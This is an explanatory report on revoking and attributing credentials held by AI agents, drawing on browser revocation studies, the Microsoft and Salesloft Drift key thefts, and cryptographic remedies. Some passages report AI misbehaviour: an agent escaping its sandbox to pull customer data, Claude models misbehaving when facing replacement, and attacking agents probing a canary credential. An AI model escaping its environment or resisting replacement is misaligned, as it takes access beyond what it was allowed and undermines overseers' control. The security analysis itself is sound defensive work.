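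Must-Staple could have ended soft-fail for the sites that adopted it. In 2018, Chung, Lok and colleagues tested all the parties whose cooperation it needed, in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* They queried 536 of the authorities' status servers every hour for over four months, from six places around the world. Of these servers, 36.8% had at least one outage, usually lasting a few hours. During one two-hour outage, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not get a status for about 163,000 of the million most popular sites.

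Firefox was the only browser that refused a Must-Staple certificate that arrived without an answer, and even Firefox accepted one on the iPhone. Chung and colleagues also tested two web server programs, Apache and Nginx, and found that both waited for the first visitor before fetching an answer. Apache also sent out expired answers, and it discarded valid ones when it had trouble reaching the authority. They concluded that the web was not ready for Must-Staple, but thought a fairly small number of companies could fix the problems.

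They did not consider the outages a serious obstacle, because an answer was typically valid for a week and a website could keep using it during an outage. But a thief can keep using an old answer too. If a website's "good" answer dates from Monday and the authority revokes the certificate on Tuesday, the thief can still present Monday's answer on Friday. The longest validity period they found was 1,251 days.

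Berbecaru and Lioy (2023), in *An Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Revocation and Related Privacy Issues*, tested six desktop browsers in a laboratory. For ordinary certificates, Chrome, Edge, Opera and Safari did not try to fetch the revocation status. Firefox checked the status of the website's own certificate but accepted it if the status server was down. Most of the browsers were stricter about Extended Validation certificates, for which an authority also verifies the organisation behind the site, but Chrome and Edge still accepted these when they could reach neither the status server nor the revocation list.

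Some of the Turin results for macOS are hard to interpret because the test server rejected the form of query the browsers sent. The certificates also came from a private test authority, so the experiment couldn't show how many real revocations would have been caught by the lists that browser makers push to their browsers.

### The web in 2025 and 2026

The web has since moved away from online queries. Aas (2025) announced in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, had switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. The main reason was privacy, because each query could reveal who was visiting which site. At its peak that year, the service received about 340 billion queries a month. Let's Encrypt now publishes revocation lists instead. In *October 2025* (2025), Google Trust Services postponed a similar change to 1 May 2026 because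 some customers needed more time.

Certificate lifetimes are also getting shorter. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) reduces the maximum in stages from 398 days to 47. No member voted against it in the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set the industry's rules. One reason given in the ballot is that status services don't protect users adequately at the internet's current scale, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. According to Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, the limit has been 200 days since 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

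Let's Encrypt has gone further by offering certificates that last 160 hours, a little over six days, as McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*. Its earlier post, *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert*, explained that they would not include an address for checking their status, because their short life reduces the need for revocation. They are optional, and the vast majority of Let's Encrypt certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

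Mozilla has shown with Firefox that revocation can work too. Mozilla's *CRLite* describes a compressed record of all the revoked certificates in the web's public certificate logs. Desktop Firefox has used it since version 137, in 2025. The browser updates its copy every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day, a thousandth of what the full lists would require. The list pushed to Chrome was twice that size but contained about 1% of revocations. Mozilla's changeover had at least one gap. A user reported to Mozilla that Firefox was accepting revoked Let's Encrypt certificates that no longer supported OCSP.

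The studies from 2015 to 2023 therefore no longer describe Firefox accurately. But the change took a decade and required a browser maker willing to collect every revocation itself.

### How long a stolen credential keeps working

The *exposure window* is the time during which a relying party may accept a credential that someone has stolen. If checks work, it is

exposure window = the shorter of (detection time + publication delay + cache lifetime) and (time left until expiry)

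Detection time runs from the theft until the operator notices and asks for revocation. Publication delay is the time the issuer then takes to publish the revocation. Cache lifetime is how long a relying party keeps using an older answer before fetching a new one.

Suppose the operator takes two days to notice and the issuer takes one day to publish. (The CA/Browser Forum requires authorities to revoke within 24 hours in some circumstances.) A relying party might keep each answer for seven days, the median period that Chung and colleagues found, or for 12 hours, as Firefox now does with its list. If the thief copies the credential just after the issuer creates it, the longest possible windows are:

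| Lifetime of the credential | Checks work, 7-day cache | Checks work, 12-hour cache | Checks blocked, soft-fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10 days | 3.5 days | 90 days |
| 6 days | 6 days | 3.5 days | 6 days |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

A thief who can block the revocation check can use the 90-day credential for 90 days instead of 10. Under hard-fail, blocking the check would give the thief no extra time, because the relying party would refuse the credential as soon as its stored answer expired. Revoking the six-day credential makes no difference if relying parties keep answers for a week, and checking the ten-minute credential makes no difference at all.

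The ten-minute figure holds only if the thief can't get a new credential. Many systems give an agent a longer-lasting secret for fetching new tokens, and a thief who copies that secret can keep renewing until the issuer refuses. With the same delays, the operator would take two days to notice, the issuer would take up to a day to act, and the last token would expire ten minutes later. The thief would then have about three days, almost as long as with a 90-day credential and a 12-hour cache. In the purchasing-agent example, nobody knows when the key was copied, so detection could account for most of the time the thief has access.

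An agent can also do a lot in ten minutes. One that made a €100 payment every second would spend €60,000. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) describes an agent that made 47 unauthorised calls to a service. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends limiting the number of operations a credential allows, because time limits work poorly for fast agents. An agent with a credential for five payments can make only five, however late the revocation arrives. This works only if somebody keeps a single count, as Zhu and Wang's ledger does for spending.

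### Does the browser evidence apply to agents?

The main reason to expect the same trouble with agents is that the party slowed down by a check often doesn't bear the harm of skipping it. A status query slows down the browser, but it is the customer who loses money if a revocation is missed. Similarly, a company that offers a tool to agents has to wait for an answer on every call, and may lose business to a competitor whose tool responds faster. The loss from a missed revocation may fall on the agent's principal or on a third party. A bank has more reason to check if the law or its contracts make it refund unauthorised payments.

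But many agent credentials can be revoked without one organisation notifying another. If a service issues an API key and checks it against its own database, it can revoke the key by changing one entry.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested an arrangement like this by sending a group of attacking agents and one legitimate agent through a single gateway. The gateway offered a *canary*, a fake credential that no honest user should need, and revoked any agent that tried it. In one run, the gateway caught three agents between 39 and 59 seconds after giving them the canary. It refused all 58 of their later requests, while the other agents kept their access because each had its own signed identity. If the agents had shared a key, the gateway would have had to cut off everyone or no one. This was a small experiment, but revocation took effect immediately because the party that withdrew access also controlled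 the gateway.

In another run, the legitimate agent lost its access because it used the planted key instead of the correct one already in its instructions. A suspension that a person could review and lift would be more suitable when the trigger is this easy to set off by mistake.

An attacker would also find it harder to block the check. In the café, the thief sits between the customer and the authority, but someone who has stolen an agent's key is usually just another client of the bank, with no control over the bank's connection to the issuer. To stop the check, the thief would have to overload the issuer's server or break into a network. Hard-fail is also more practical for the bank, because an agent can retry the payment in a few minutes, while a person would be stuck waiting for a page to load.

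These arguments are strongest for tokens that last minutes, but a large part of the agent world doesn't use them. Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting the two. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers:

| How the server checks who is calling | Share of servers |
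|---|---|
| No authentication | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 29.00% |

*Exposed by Design* (2026) found an even lower share of servers using OAuth in a closer audit of 414 internet-facing servers, where 380 lacked it. It also found 687 tools, across 640 servers, that offered to run system commands without requiring a credential. The two samples are not directly comparable, but both suggest that OAuth is still the exception.

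A server without authentication has no credential to revoke. A static key normally has no expiry date, so a stolen key can keep working for as long as the operator fails to notice the theft. The service could revoke it instantly, but only once someone asked. OAuth tokens aren't necessarily short-lived either, because the issuer chooses how long each one lasts. These figures show how servers authenticate callers but don't measure how quickly they would refuse a revoked token.

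A service that runs on many machines can also be slow to act on its own revocations, because one machine may receive the notice while another still accepts the token. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) addresses this problem. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares it to a computer whose processors each keep a copy of the same data and must detect when a copy is out of date. It derives limits on how out of date each machine's information can get under four revocation strategies, and tests those limits by simulation.

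The browser evidence applies best to agents whose credentials one organisation issues and another accepts without checking with the issuer. It applies much less to services that check their own tokens, where the bigger risks are static keys and slow detection.

### Chains that services check offline

Delegation brings back the browsers' problem, because an agent can pass on a narrower version of its authority without contacting the issuer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* calls revocation down a chain of delegations "largely unsolved". If the firm cuts off the purchasing agent, a sub-agent may still have a valid signed credential, and the issuer may not know the credential exists.

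Macaroons are easier to revoke because the bank that issued one also has to check it. Every narrowed copy has the same serial number, so the bank can stop all of them by refusing that number, but this also stops sub-agents that did nothing wrong. Any service that trusts the firm's public key can check a chain of signed certificates by itself, so each of those services has to learn of the revocation.

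*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes three ways to enforce the revocation of a token, all of which take time. A service can ask a central server whether the token is still valid. It can require the agent to refresh the token, and the refresh fails if the token has been revoked. Or each token can refer to its parent, and the service can check every link up to the top. The last method lets a principal cut off one branch without affecting the others, but the delay grows with the length of the chain. If each query took 100 milliseconds, the median delay that Mozilla measured for OCSP, a chain of five links would add half a second to every request.

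Branches of delegation can also join. Suppose the paper-buying sub-agent that the firms Ash and Birch share passes work on to a delivery agent. If Ash withdraws, the delivery agent should keep working, because its authority also comes from Birch. Under the requirements in *VERA* (2026), revoking a single act of delegation stops only those agents that have no other source of authority. If Ash and Birch withdraw at the same moment, the system has to consider the two withdrawals together. Otherwise each withdrawal would appear to leave the other firm's authority in place, and the delivery agent would keep working.

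VERA also requires that a service be able to check whether authority has been revoked using signed evidence it already has. This avoids a query and its delay, but yesterday's evidence can't include a revocation from this morning, so the evidence needs a maximum age.

Such evidence can take the form of a *status list*, a signed file in which the issuer publishes one bit for each credential, set to 0 if the credential is good and 1 if the issuer has revoked it. A list for a million credentials takes up 125 kilobytes before compression, and a service that downloads the whole list doesn't reveal which agent it is dealing with. *Provable Authority* would let the maximum age depend on the risk. A supplier might accept a day-old list from an agent that asks for prices, while the bank insists on one from the past five minutes before it pays €4,000.

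A *heartbeat-renewed* credential works only while its issuer keeps sending short signed renewals, one every few minutes. A thief who blocks these messages therefore disables the stolen credential instead of keeping it usable. If each sub-agent's renewal also depends on its parent's, ending the parent's authority also ends the whole branch's within a few minutes. Zhu and Wang cite one such design for swarms of agents, *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*.

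The disadvantage is that a fault at the issuer also stops every honest agent. Browser makers objected to hard-fail for the same reason, and the objection is reasonable for an agent that monitors a hospital's equipment. For an agent that buys office supplies, an interruption of a few hours seems acceptable.

The issuer can also announce revocations as they happen. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard way to send such security notices between organisations almost immediately. It removes most of the cache delay for services that subscribe, but a service that misses a notice needs some other way to find out. (Work that is already running when a notice arrives is a separate problem, which *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) addresses.)

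### When the service and the principal disagree

A missed revocation leaves two parties with accurate records that support opposite conclusions. Suppose the firm had revoked the purchasing agent's authority at noon on 17 March and the issuer had published this at 3 p.m. The bank had fetched a "good" status on the 16th and was keeping it for a week. On the 18th, the agent ordered the payment of €4,000. The bank's records would show a valid signature, a good status and an amount within the limit, while the firm's would show that the agent had no authority. The firm would disown the payment and the bank would refuse to return the money.

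If a principal had to answer for everything a service accepted before receiving notice, a service could protect itself by never asking. It would be fairer to assign each part of the exposure window to the party that controls it. The operator or principal would answer for slow detection, the issuer for slow publication, and the relying party for relying on an old answer. In this case, the bank would bear the loss unless the firm had agreed that a week-old status was acceptable. (A supplier that knew nothing of the withdrawal might still hold the firm to an order under the law of apparent authority.)

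To apply such a rule, an investigator needs to know when the firm asked for the revocation, when the issuer published it, and what the bank had received when it paid. A signed and dated status answer is good evidence of what the bank had received, so the bank should keep it with the payment record. Under soft-fail, the bank should also record whether it received a "good" answer or no answer. If its log contains only "accepted" in both cases, nobody can tell later whether the bank received outdated information or paid without any.

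Short-lived credentials reduce the number of these disputes but can leave less evidence. An issuer can end an agent's authority by not renewing its credential, which may leave no record of who made the decision or why. The operator should record both anyway. Mozilla found that about half of all web revocations are made without a stated reason. If the firm withdrew a key because the agent had finished its work, the earlier payments are unaffected, but if it did so because of a theft, every recent signature is in doubt.

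## Attributing actions after a key has been stolen

On 25 March, the purchasing agent's operator discovered that someone had copied the agent's signing key. The discovery made every signature from that key harder to attribute, including the one on the €4,000 payment of 18 March, because a valid signature shows that someone used the key but not whether it was the agent or the thief.

### What a signature proves at different times

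How much a signature proves depends on when someone made it:

| Period | Who could have signed | What a valid signature proves |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | The agent, or anyone the operator allowed to use the key | The order came from the operator's side |
| From the theft until the operator stops using the key | The agent or the thief | One of them signed |
| After revocation, once the operator has stopped using the key | The thief | Someone is misusing the key |

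The second period includes any days between discovering the theft and revoking the key. The last row holds only if the operator has stopped signing with the old key. If a forgotten copy of the agent is still using it, genuine and forged signatures are mixed again.

The date of the payment is certain, because the bank sent the money on 18 March. The operator didn't know about the copy until a week later, so the payment can't belong to the last period. Whether it belongs to the first or the second depends on when the key was stolen, and all anyone knows is that this happened between the key's creation and 25 March.

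An investigator therefore needs evidence other than the signature. If the operator's records contain the agent's reasoning about the invoice, followed by an order for the same amount, the agent probably signed the order. If the bank received the order from a network address the agent had never used, a thief is more likely to have signed it. Neither is conclusive, since the operator could have written the records afterwards or sent the order from an unfamiliar address.

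### Blaming the agent and inventing a theft

Investigators can make two opposite mistakes. One is to blame the agent for what a thief did. The operator might then replace a model that had worked properly, and the firm might sue the model developer over the update of 10 March. If nobody had noticed the theft, the thief would also still have a working key.

The other mistake is to believe a false claim that the key was stolen. Such a claim allows *false repudiation*, in which a signer disowns a signature it made. An operator whose agent has paid a fraudulent invoice has an obvious motive to do this, especially if its contract makes it liable only for faults in the agent. It could even leak the key on purpose, so that strangers really do have it, and then cast doubt on every earlier signature.

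The timing in the example favours the operator if it told the firm about the copied key on 25 March, almost four weeks before the supplier complained. An operator that first mentions a theft after a complaint deserves more suspicion. But an operator that noticed the bad payment early could have prepared its excuse in advance.

### DigiNotar and Heartbleed

In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its systems to sign certificates for websites the intruder didn't own. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates (*Black Tulip*, 2012). One of them, issued on 10 July, let its holder impersonate Google. About 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran, encountered it before DigiNotar revoked it on 29 August.

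DigiNotar had noticed the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the fraudulent certificates it could find, but it had missed the Google one. It kept its logs on the servers the intruder had taken over, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The intruder could therefore have acted without leaving a suspicious entry, and nobody could produce a complete list of what the intruder had signed.

When nobody can tell a thief's signatures from genuine ones, the only safe course may be to reject them all. DigiNotar's status server normally returned "good" for any certificate it had no record of revoking. On 1 September, the company changed the server to return "revoked" for any certificate it had no record of issuing. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar entirely, so browsers also rejected the certificates of its honest customers, including parts of the Dutch government. The company went bankrupt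 that month.

The intruder used DigiNotar's own equipment to make the signatures, so there was no need to copy its keys. An attacker could do the same to an agent whose key is locked in secure hardware by taking over the program that sends signing requests to the hardware.

The Heartbleed software flaw, disclosed in April 2014, left even less evidence to investigate. Mutton (2014) pointed out in *Certificate revocation* that most web servers' access logs would probably show no trace of a stolen key. The flaw had been in the software since 2012. Site owners couldn't tell whether or when anyone had taken their key, so they had to treat two years of its use as doubtful.

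The remedy was to install a corrected version of the software, create a new key, get a certificate for it and revoke the old certificate. Authorities revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the first week, according to Mutton. But Durumeric, Li and colleagues, in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), found that only about 10% of the vulnerable sites they followed replaced their certificates within a month. Of the sites that did, only 19% also revoked the old certificate, and 14% kept the same secret key.

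When a site didn't revoke its old certificate, a thief with the key could go on impersonating the site until that certificate expired, possibly years later. If the site had reused its key, the thief's copy also worked with the new certificate, so replacing the certificate gave no protection against the thief. An operator that gives its agent a new certificate after a theft needs to check that the certificate uses a new key.

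### The stolen Microsoft key

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) covers the best-documented theft of a signing key. In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and the Board describes as affiliated with China used a Microsoft key to create tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. It had access to some of the mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

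Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But Microsoft replaced keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them in 2021 after a major outage, so the key was still valid two years later. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the way Microsoft checked tokens meant it also worked for government and business accounts.

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team detected unusual activity on 15 June using a log of mailbox access that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June. The group almost immediately began sending deceptive emails to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested that its old method no longer worked.

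Microsoft could then identify the group's activity with high confidence, because its own identity system no longer signed anything with the revoked key and any new signature had to come from the group. The group kept trying to use the key, and its failed attempts helped Microsoft establish how far the intrusion had reached. Microsoft believes it eventually determined the exact number of people targeted.

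Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft, including an insider and a quantum computer, but nine months later it still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key. In September 2023, it said the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails). It soon realised that it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the statement until March 2024. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft lacked the logs to settle the question.

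Missing logs hindered the victims too. Microsoft switched on detailed logging for the Commerce Department when the department learned that it had been attacked, but hadn't collected the earlier data because the department had not been paying for it. Even the published start date of 15 May was uncertain, because logs were usually kept for only 30 days.

One of Microsoft's theories involves a company it bought in 2020. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the device of an engineer there. Microsoft gave the engineer access to its own network, and in 2021 the group used this access to look for information about identity systems. Microsoft thinks this intrusion was probably connected with the stolen key but has no direct evidence. Whoever bought the purchasing agent's operator on 20 March could likewise have acquired a key that had already been stolen.

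Regaining control of a stolen key doesn't reveal who used it. Microsoft regained control of its key in nine days and largely established who had used it over the following weeks, but both results are incomplete because the theft remains unexplained. A company that doesn't know how it lost one key can't be sure that the new one is safe, and the Cyber Safety Review Board noted that the group might have taken other keys too. An ordinary operator would probably do worse at attribution. It could replace the purchasing agent's key in minutes, but the agent would have been using the old one until then, so no simple test would distinguish its signatures from the thief's.

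### Tokens stolen from an AI chat agent

In August 2025, a thief used tokens stolen from Drift, an AI agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. Drift is a chatbot that answers visitors on companies' websites. It held tokens for its customers' other systems, chiefly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a report by Google's security researchers, describes the thefts. The thief was using the tokens by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August, so they worked for about 12 days after the first known misuse.

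The number of victims is less certain. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and itself a victim, said that hundreds of organisations were affected, and CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* put the figure at up to 700. By September, 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Since the tokens were genuine, a customer's Salesforce system would treat the thief as Drift. Victims told the two apart mainly by network address. Salesloft explained on its *Trust Center* that real Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and that customers should treat any successful connection with a Drift token from another address as suspect. Salesloft and Google also published addresses and program names the thief had used.

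This test takes little effort and worked well here because the agent ran on a few known machines and the thief used different ones. It would fail against a thief who worked from inside the agent's own servers. It is also harder to use for agents that run on rented machines, whose addresses can change from day to day.

Cloudflare reconstructed its own case almost to the second. The thief logged in on 12 August and spent several days exploring. On 17 August, the thief copied the text of customers' support requests in just over three minutes, then deleted the job that did the copying. Cloudflare pieced the events together from other logs. It also found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

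Most victims regained control before they knew they had lost it. Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported, gave no indication that anyone had stolen the old tokens. Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. The software company Elastic received no notification and found through its own investigation that an email account had been exposed. Salesloft at first believed that only customers who connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the thief had also taken tokens for email.

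Salesloft traced the intrusion to its account on GitHub, a platform for storing code. The thief had been using the account since March. Salesloft published this finding in September but did not explain how the thief had got into the account, as CyberScoop noted.

Estimates of when a theft happened can also be badly wrong. In April 2026, the web hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began with tokens stolen from Context.ai, the maker of an AI tool. The security firm Trend Micro first dated the original theft to about June 2024, 22 months before the disclosure. It later revised the date to about February 2026, two months before the disclosure. According to The Stack, another firm had inferred the February date from its only record of a compromise at Context.ai in the relevant period. If an agent had been signing contracts with a key stolen in the same theft, the revision would have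 restored confidence in 20 months of contracts.

Sometimes the person responsible supplies the answer. In October 2026, an unknown party retrieved customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, which provides login systems for other companies. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) dates the first access to 25 October and reports that WorkOS noticed it and closed off the tool on the 30th. WorkOS first identified the intruder in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 6 November, as a security researcher's AI agent that had left its test environment. The company knew this because the researcher had come forward. The public accounts describe gaps in the tool's security and don't mention a stolen key, but the order of events was the same as with Drift. WorkOS regained control on the day it noticed the intrusion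 and found out whose agent it was later, with outside help.

### Dating signatures and listing every use of a key

Cryptographers have developed several ways to limit the damage from a stolen key. The simplest is a *trusted timestamp*, which an independent service adds to a signed document:

1. The bank computes a hash of the signed order and sends it to the service.
2. The service adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result.
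3. Later, anyone can recompute the hash and check the service's signature.

The timestamp proves that the signed order existed when it was stamped. If the thief copied the key on 20 March, an order stamped on the 18th can't be the thief's. If relying parties reject orders without a timestamp, the thief also can't create an order in April and pass it off as one from early March. But the timestamp doesn't show when the key was stolen, so it adds little to what the bank already knows about the payment of 18 March. It would be more useful for a contract or an approval, which may not be recorded anywhere else until someone produces it.

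A transparency log, the public list whose entries nobody can change unnoticed, can also show every use of the key. Suppose the bank pays only orders that appear in such a log. The thief then has to enter forged orders there too. The operator can run a program that compares the log with the orders the agent actually sent, and an order without a match reveals the theft within minutes. (Engineers at Google developed a similar public log for web certificates after the DigiNotar case, so that site owners could notice certificates they had never requested.)

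The log can't show whether the operator is telling the truth when it disowns an order. But it makes it harder to disown an order falsely, because the firm can require the operator to object within a day of each entry. An operator that saw the €4,000 order in the log on 18 March but objected only after the supplier complained would have a weak case.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends a related measure for token issuers, and Google already uses it where it can. The issuer records each token in a database when creating it, and accepts only tokens in the database. A thief with the signing key could still produce a valid signature, but the issuer would have no record of the token. This wouldn't work for an outside service that checks signatures without consulting the issuer.

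### Keys that can't sign for the past

With ordinary signatures, a thief who copies the key today can sign an order and date it last month. Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A Forward-Secure Digital Signature Scheme*, showed how to prevent this by changing the secret key at regular intervals while the public key stays the same.

In a simplified version, the secret key for each day is a number, and the signer gets the next day's number by squaring it and taking the remainder after division by a large number *N*:

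sⱼ = (sⱼ₋₁)² mod *N*

The signer then erases the old number. Squaring is easy, but finding a square root in this arithmetic is as hard as splitting *N* into its prime factors, which nobody can do in practice if *N* is large enough and the factors are secret. The public key is the number at the end of the chain.

With *N* = 77 and a starting number of 2, the keys for the next three days are 4, 16 and 25 (16² is 256, which leaves 25 after division by 77). One more squaring gives the public key, 9. A signature for the second day states the day and proves that the signer knows a number that becomes 9 after two squarings, without revealing the number. A thief who copies 16 on the second day can compute 25 and sign for the third day, but can't work backwards to sign for the first. (With a number as small as 77, anyone could find the roots by trial. A real *N* has hundreds of digits, and the published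 scheme uses several such chains side by side.)

If the purchasing agent had changed its key every night in this way and the thief had copied it on 20 March, the thief could not have forged an order dated 18 March. Signatures from before the theft would remain reliable evidence even though the thief had the current key. However, a thief who had copied the key on 15 March could still forge an order dated 18 March, and the scheme provides no way to tell when the key was copied.

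The scheme also depends on the operator erasing the old keys. A full backup from 1 March would contain that day's key, and anyone who obtained the backup could compute all the later ones. Operators should therefore leave the signing key out of backups. An operator that secretly keeps an old key can also backdate orders, so a relying party that distrusts the operator still needs a timestamp.

### Committing in advance to the next key

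After a theft, both the operator and the thief can sign messages with the current key, so a bank that receives the message "please use this new key from now on" can't tell which of them sent it. Samuel Smith's Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI), first published in 2019, solves this with *pre-rotation*, in which the owner commits to the next key before anything goes wrong. For the purchasing agent, it would work as follows:

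1. On 1 March, the operator creates two key pairs, A and B. It publishes A's public key and a hash of B's public key, and stores B's secret key offline, away from the agent.
2. The agent signs its orders with A.
3. On 25 March, the operator learns that someone has copied A. It publishes B's public key and the hash of a third key, C, and signs this announcement with B.
4. The bank hashes B's public key and finds that the result matches the hash from 1 March. It accepts B and stops accepting A.

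The thief can't make this announcement, because neither A nor the hash reveals B's secret key. The operator recovers the agent's identity without convincing a certificate authority that it is the rightful owner. Pre-rotation fails if the thief has also stolen B, and a bank that hasn't received the announcement will keep accepting A.

Replacing the stolen key only restores control. The bank knows which key to trust after 25 March, but it can't tell from the signature who placed the order of 18 March, because that order was signed with key A, and both the agent and the thief could have had A that day.

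Pre-rotation also means that an agent's buyer needs its next key as well as its current one. If the operator had sold only the agent on 20 March and handed over A but kept B, it could have taken the agent's identity back at any time. The buyer should get B, switch to it immediately and commit to a new key that the seller has never held.

### Dividing power among several keys

If one key can authorize every action, a thief who steals it can take any of them. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examines programs that download and install their own updates, where one stolen key could let a thief install harmful software on every user's computer. Its design, the basis of The Update Framework, gives separate keys to separate roles and requires several signatures for the most dangerous actions. For example, one role approves the software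 itself, while another only confirms that the list of updates is current. The second role signs so often that its key must stay online, where it is easier to steal, but that key can't approve any software.

A firm could divide authority over its purchasing agent in the same way:

| Role | Signatures required | What a thief could do with one of the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing any of the other keys | Two of three company officers, with keys stored offline | Nothing |
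| Approving a new supplier | The accountant and the head of purchasing | Nothing |
| Ordering a payment | The agent | Pay suppliers that are already approved, up to the limit |

This mainly limits harm and helps the firm regain control, because two officers can replace the agent's key even if the thief has it. But it also narrows the possible explanations. If the €4,000 went to a false supplier, a thief with only the agent's key couldn't have both approved the supplier and paid it. Either the accountant and the head of purchasing approved the supplier by mistake, or someone obtained their keys too.

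Requiring a second key also makes it harder for an operator or an officer to claim a theft that never happened. If each key has a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are independent, the chance that both are stolen that year is 0.04%. The thefts won't be independent if both keys are on the same server, or if one person quietly holds both. A firm gains very little by giving the second key to another AI agent run by the same operator.

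The Update Framework attaches each signature separately, so an investigator can see which keys approved an action. Some newer *threshold signature* schemes instead combine the contributions into one signature that looks the same whichever two of the three officers took part. This protects the officers' privacy, but the firm then needs another record of who signed.

### Who should have to prove a theft

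When the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. For business payments in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally puts the loss on the customer if the customer and the bank had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the thief didn't get in through anyone the customer had trusted with payments or through a source the customer controlled. For electronic transfers by consumers, US law instead requires the bank to prove that the customer authorised the payment.

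In a similar case under Article 4A, the firm would have to show that the key hadn't leaked from its own side, and a court might have to decide whether the operator's server counted as a source the firm controlled. The firm would struggle to prove anything about a server it had never seen. Between the firm and the operator, the burden should therefore fall on the operator, which chose where to store the key and what to log.

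It is harder to decide how much the operator should have to prove. It shouldn't have to explain how the theft happened, since Microsoft couldn't do this with far greater resources. But Microsoft and Drift's customers could both show that particular uses of a credential were not genuine. A fair rule would require similar evidence about the disputed payment, such as an unfamiliar network address or an order missing from an independent record of what the agent sent. If the operator had kept no such records, the firm could treat the signature as the agent's.

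This rule will sometimes be unfair to an honest operator. The thief in the Drift case deleted evidence, and a small company might have had no other logs to fall back on. The operator can reduce this risk by storing copies of its logs with someone else and buying insurance, neither of which the supplier or the firm can do for it. The Cyber Safety Review Board advises cloud companies to keep records of access to signing keys while each key is in use and for at least two years afterwards. That would be a reasonable standard for an operator whose agent spends other people's money.

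The burden of proof should stay with whoever was responsible for protecting the key. Microsoft's customers had no part in protecting the key that Storm-0558 stole, and most of them couldn't have seen the forged tokens in their logs, so asking them to prove a theft would make no sense.

The firm can also avoid much of the dispute by making the operator liable for losses from a stolen key as well as for the agent's own faults. The supplier and the firm could then get their money back without waiting for an investigation that may be inconclusive. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare similarly accepted responsibility to its customers for the tools it had chosen, even though the intruder had broken into another company. The operator would still have reason to find out who signed the order of 18 March, because a faulty supplier check and a badly stored key need different repairs.

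## Retiring an agent

The operator shut down the purchasing agent on 31 March, 20 days before the supplier complained. What else the operator did determines whether anyone could still answer the complaint.

Retiring an agent means ending its authority, settling the work it has started, and keeping what people will need to answer later claims. Stopping the process does none of these, because the agent's key still works and any order it has placed is still pending. Deleting the agent's account may end some of its authority, but it can also destroy the record of what the agent did.

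Surapani and colleagues describe four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. The states are meant to stop people from treating revocation as deletion. A retired agent can't act, but its entry stays in the register, so someone who finds its name on an old payment order can look up who owned it and who ran it.

Ending an agent's authority can make it harder to settle unfinished work, because the agent can no longer cancel a reservation or ask for a refund. The operator can use the suspended state to block new purchases, give a person a narrow grant to cancel orders and collect refunds, and then retire the agent. After a theft there is no time for this, so the operator should revoke the key at once and settle the rest by other means.

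The operator shouldn't rely on the agent to retire itself. According to Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse.

### What a shutdown leaves behind

Suppose that by 31 March the purchasing agent had left four things unfinished:

- a payment order waiting in a queue at the bank
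- a scheduled job that orders paper on the first of each month
- a reservation for 20 chairs, which the supplier will charge for on 3 April unless someone cancels
- a token that a sub-agent had derived from the agent's own

Any of these could lead to a purchase after the program had stopped.

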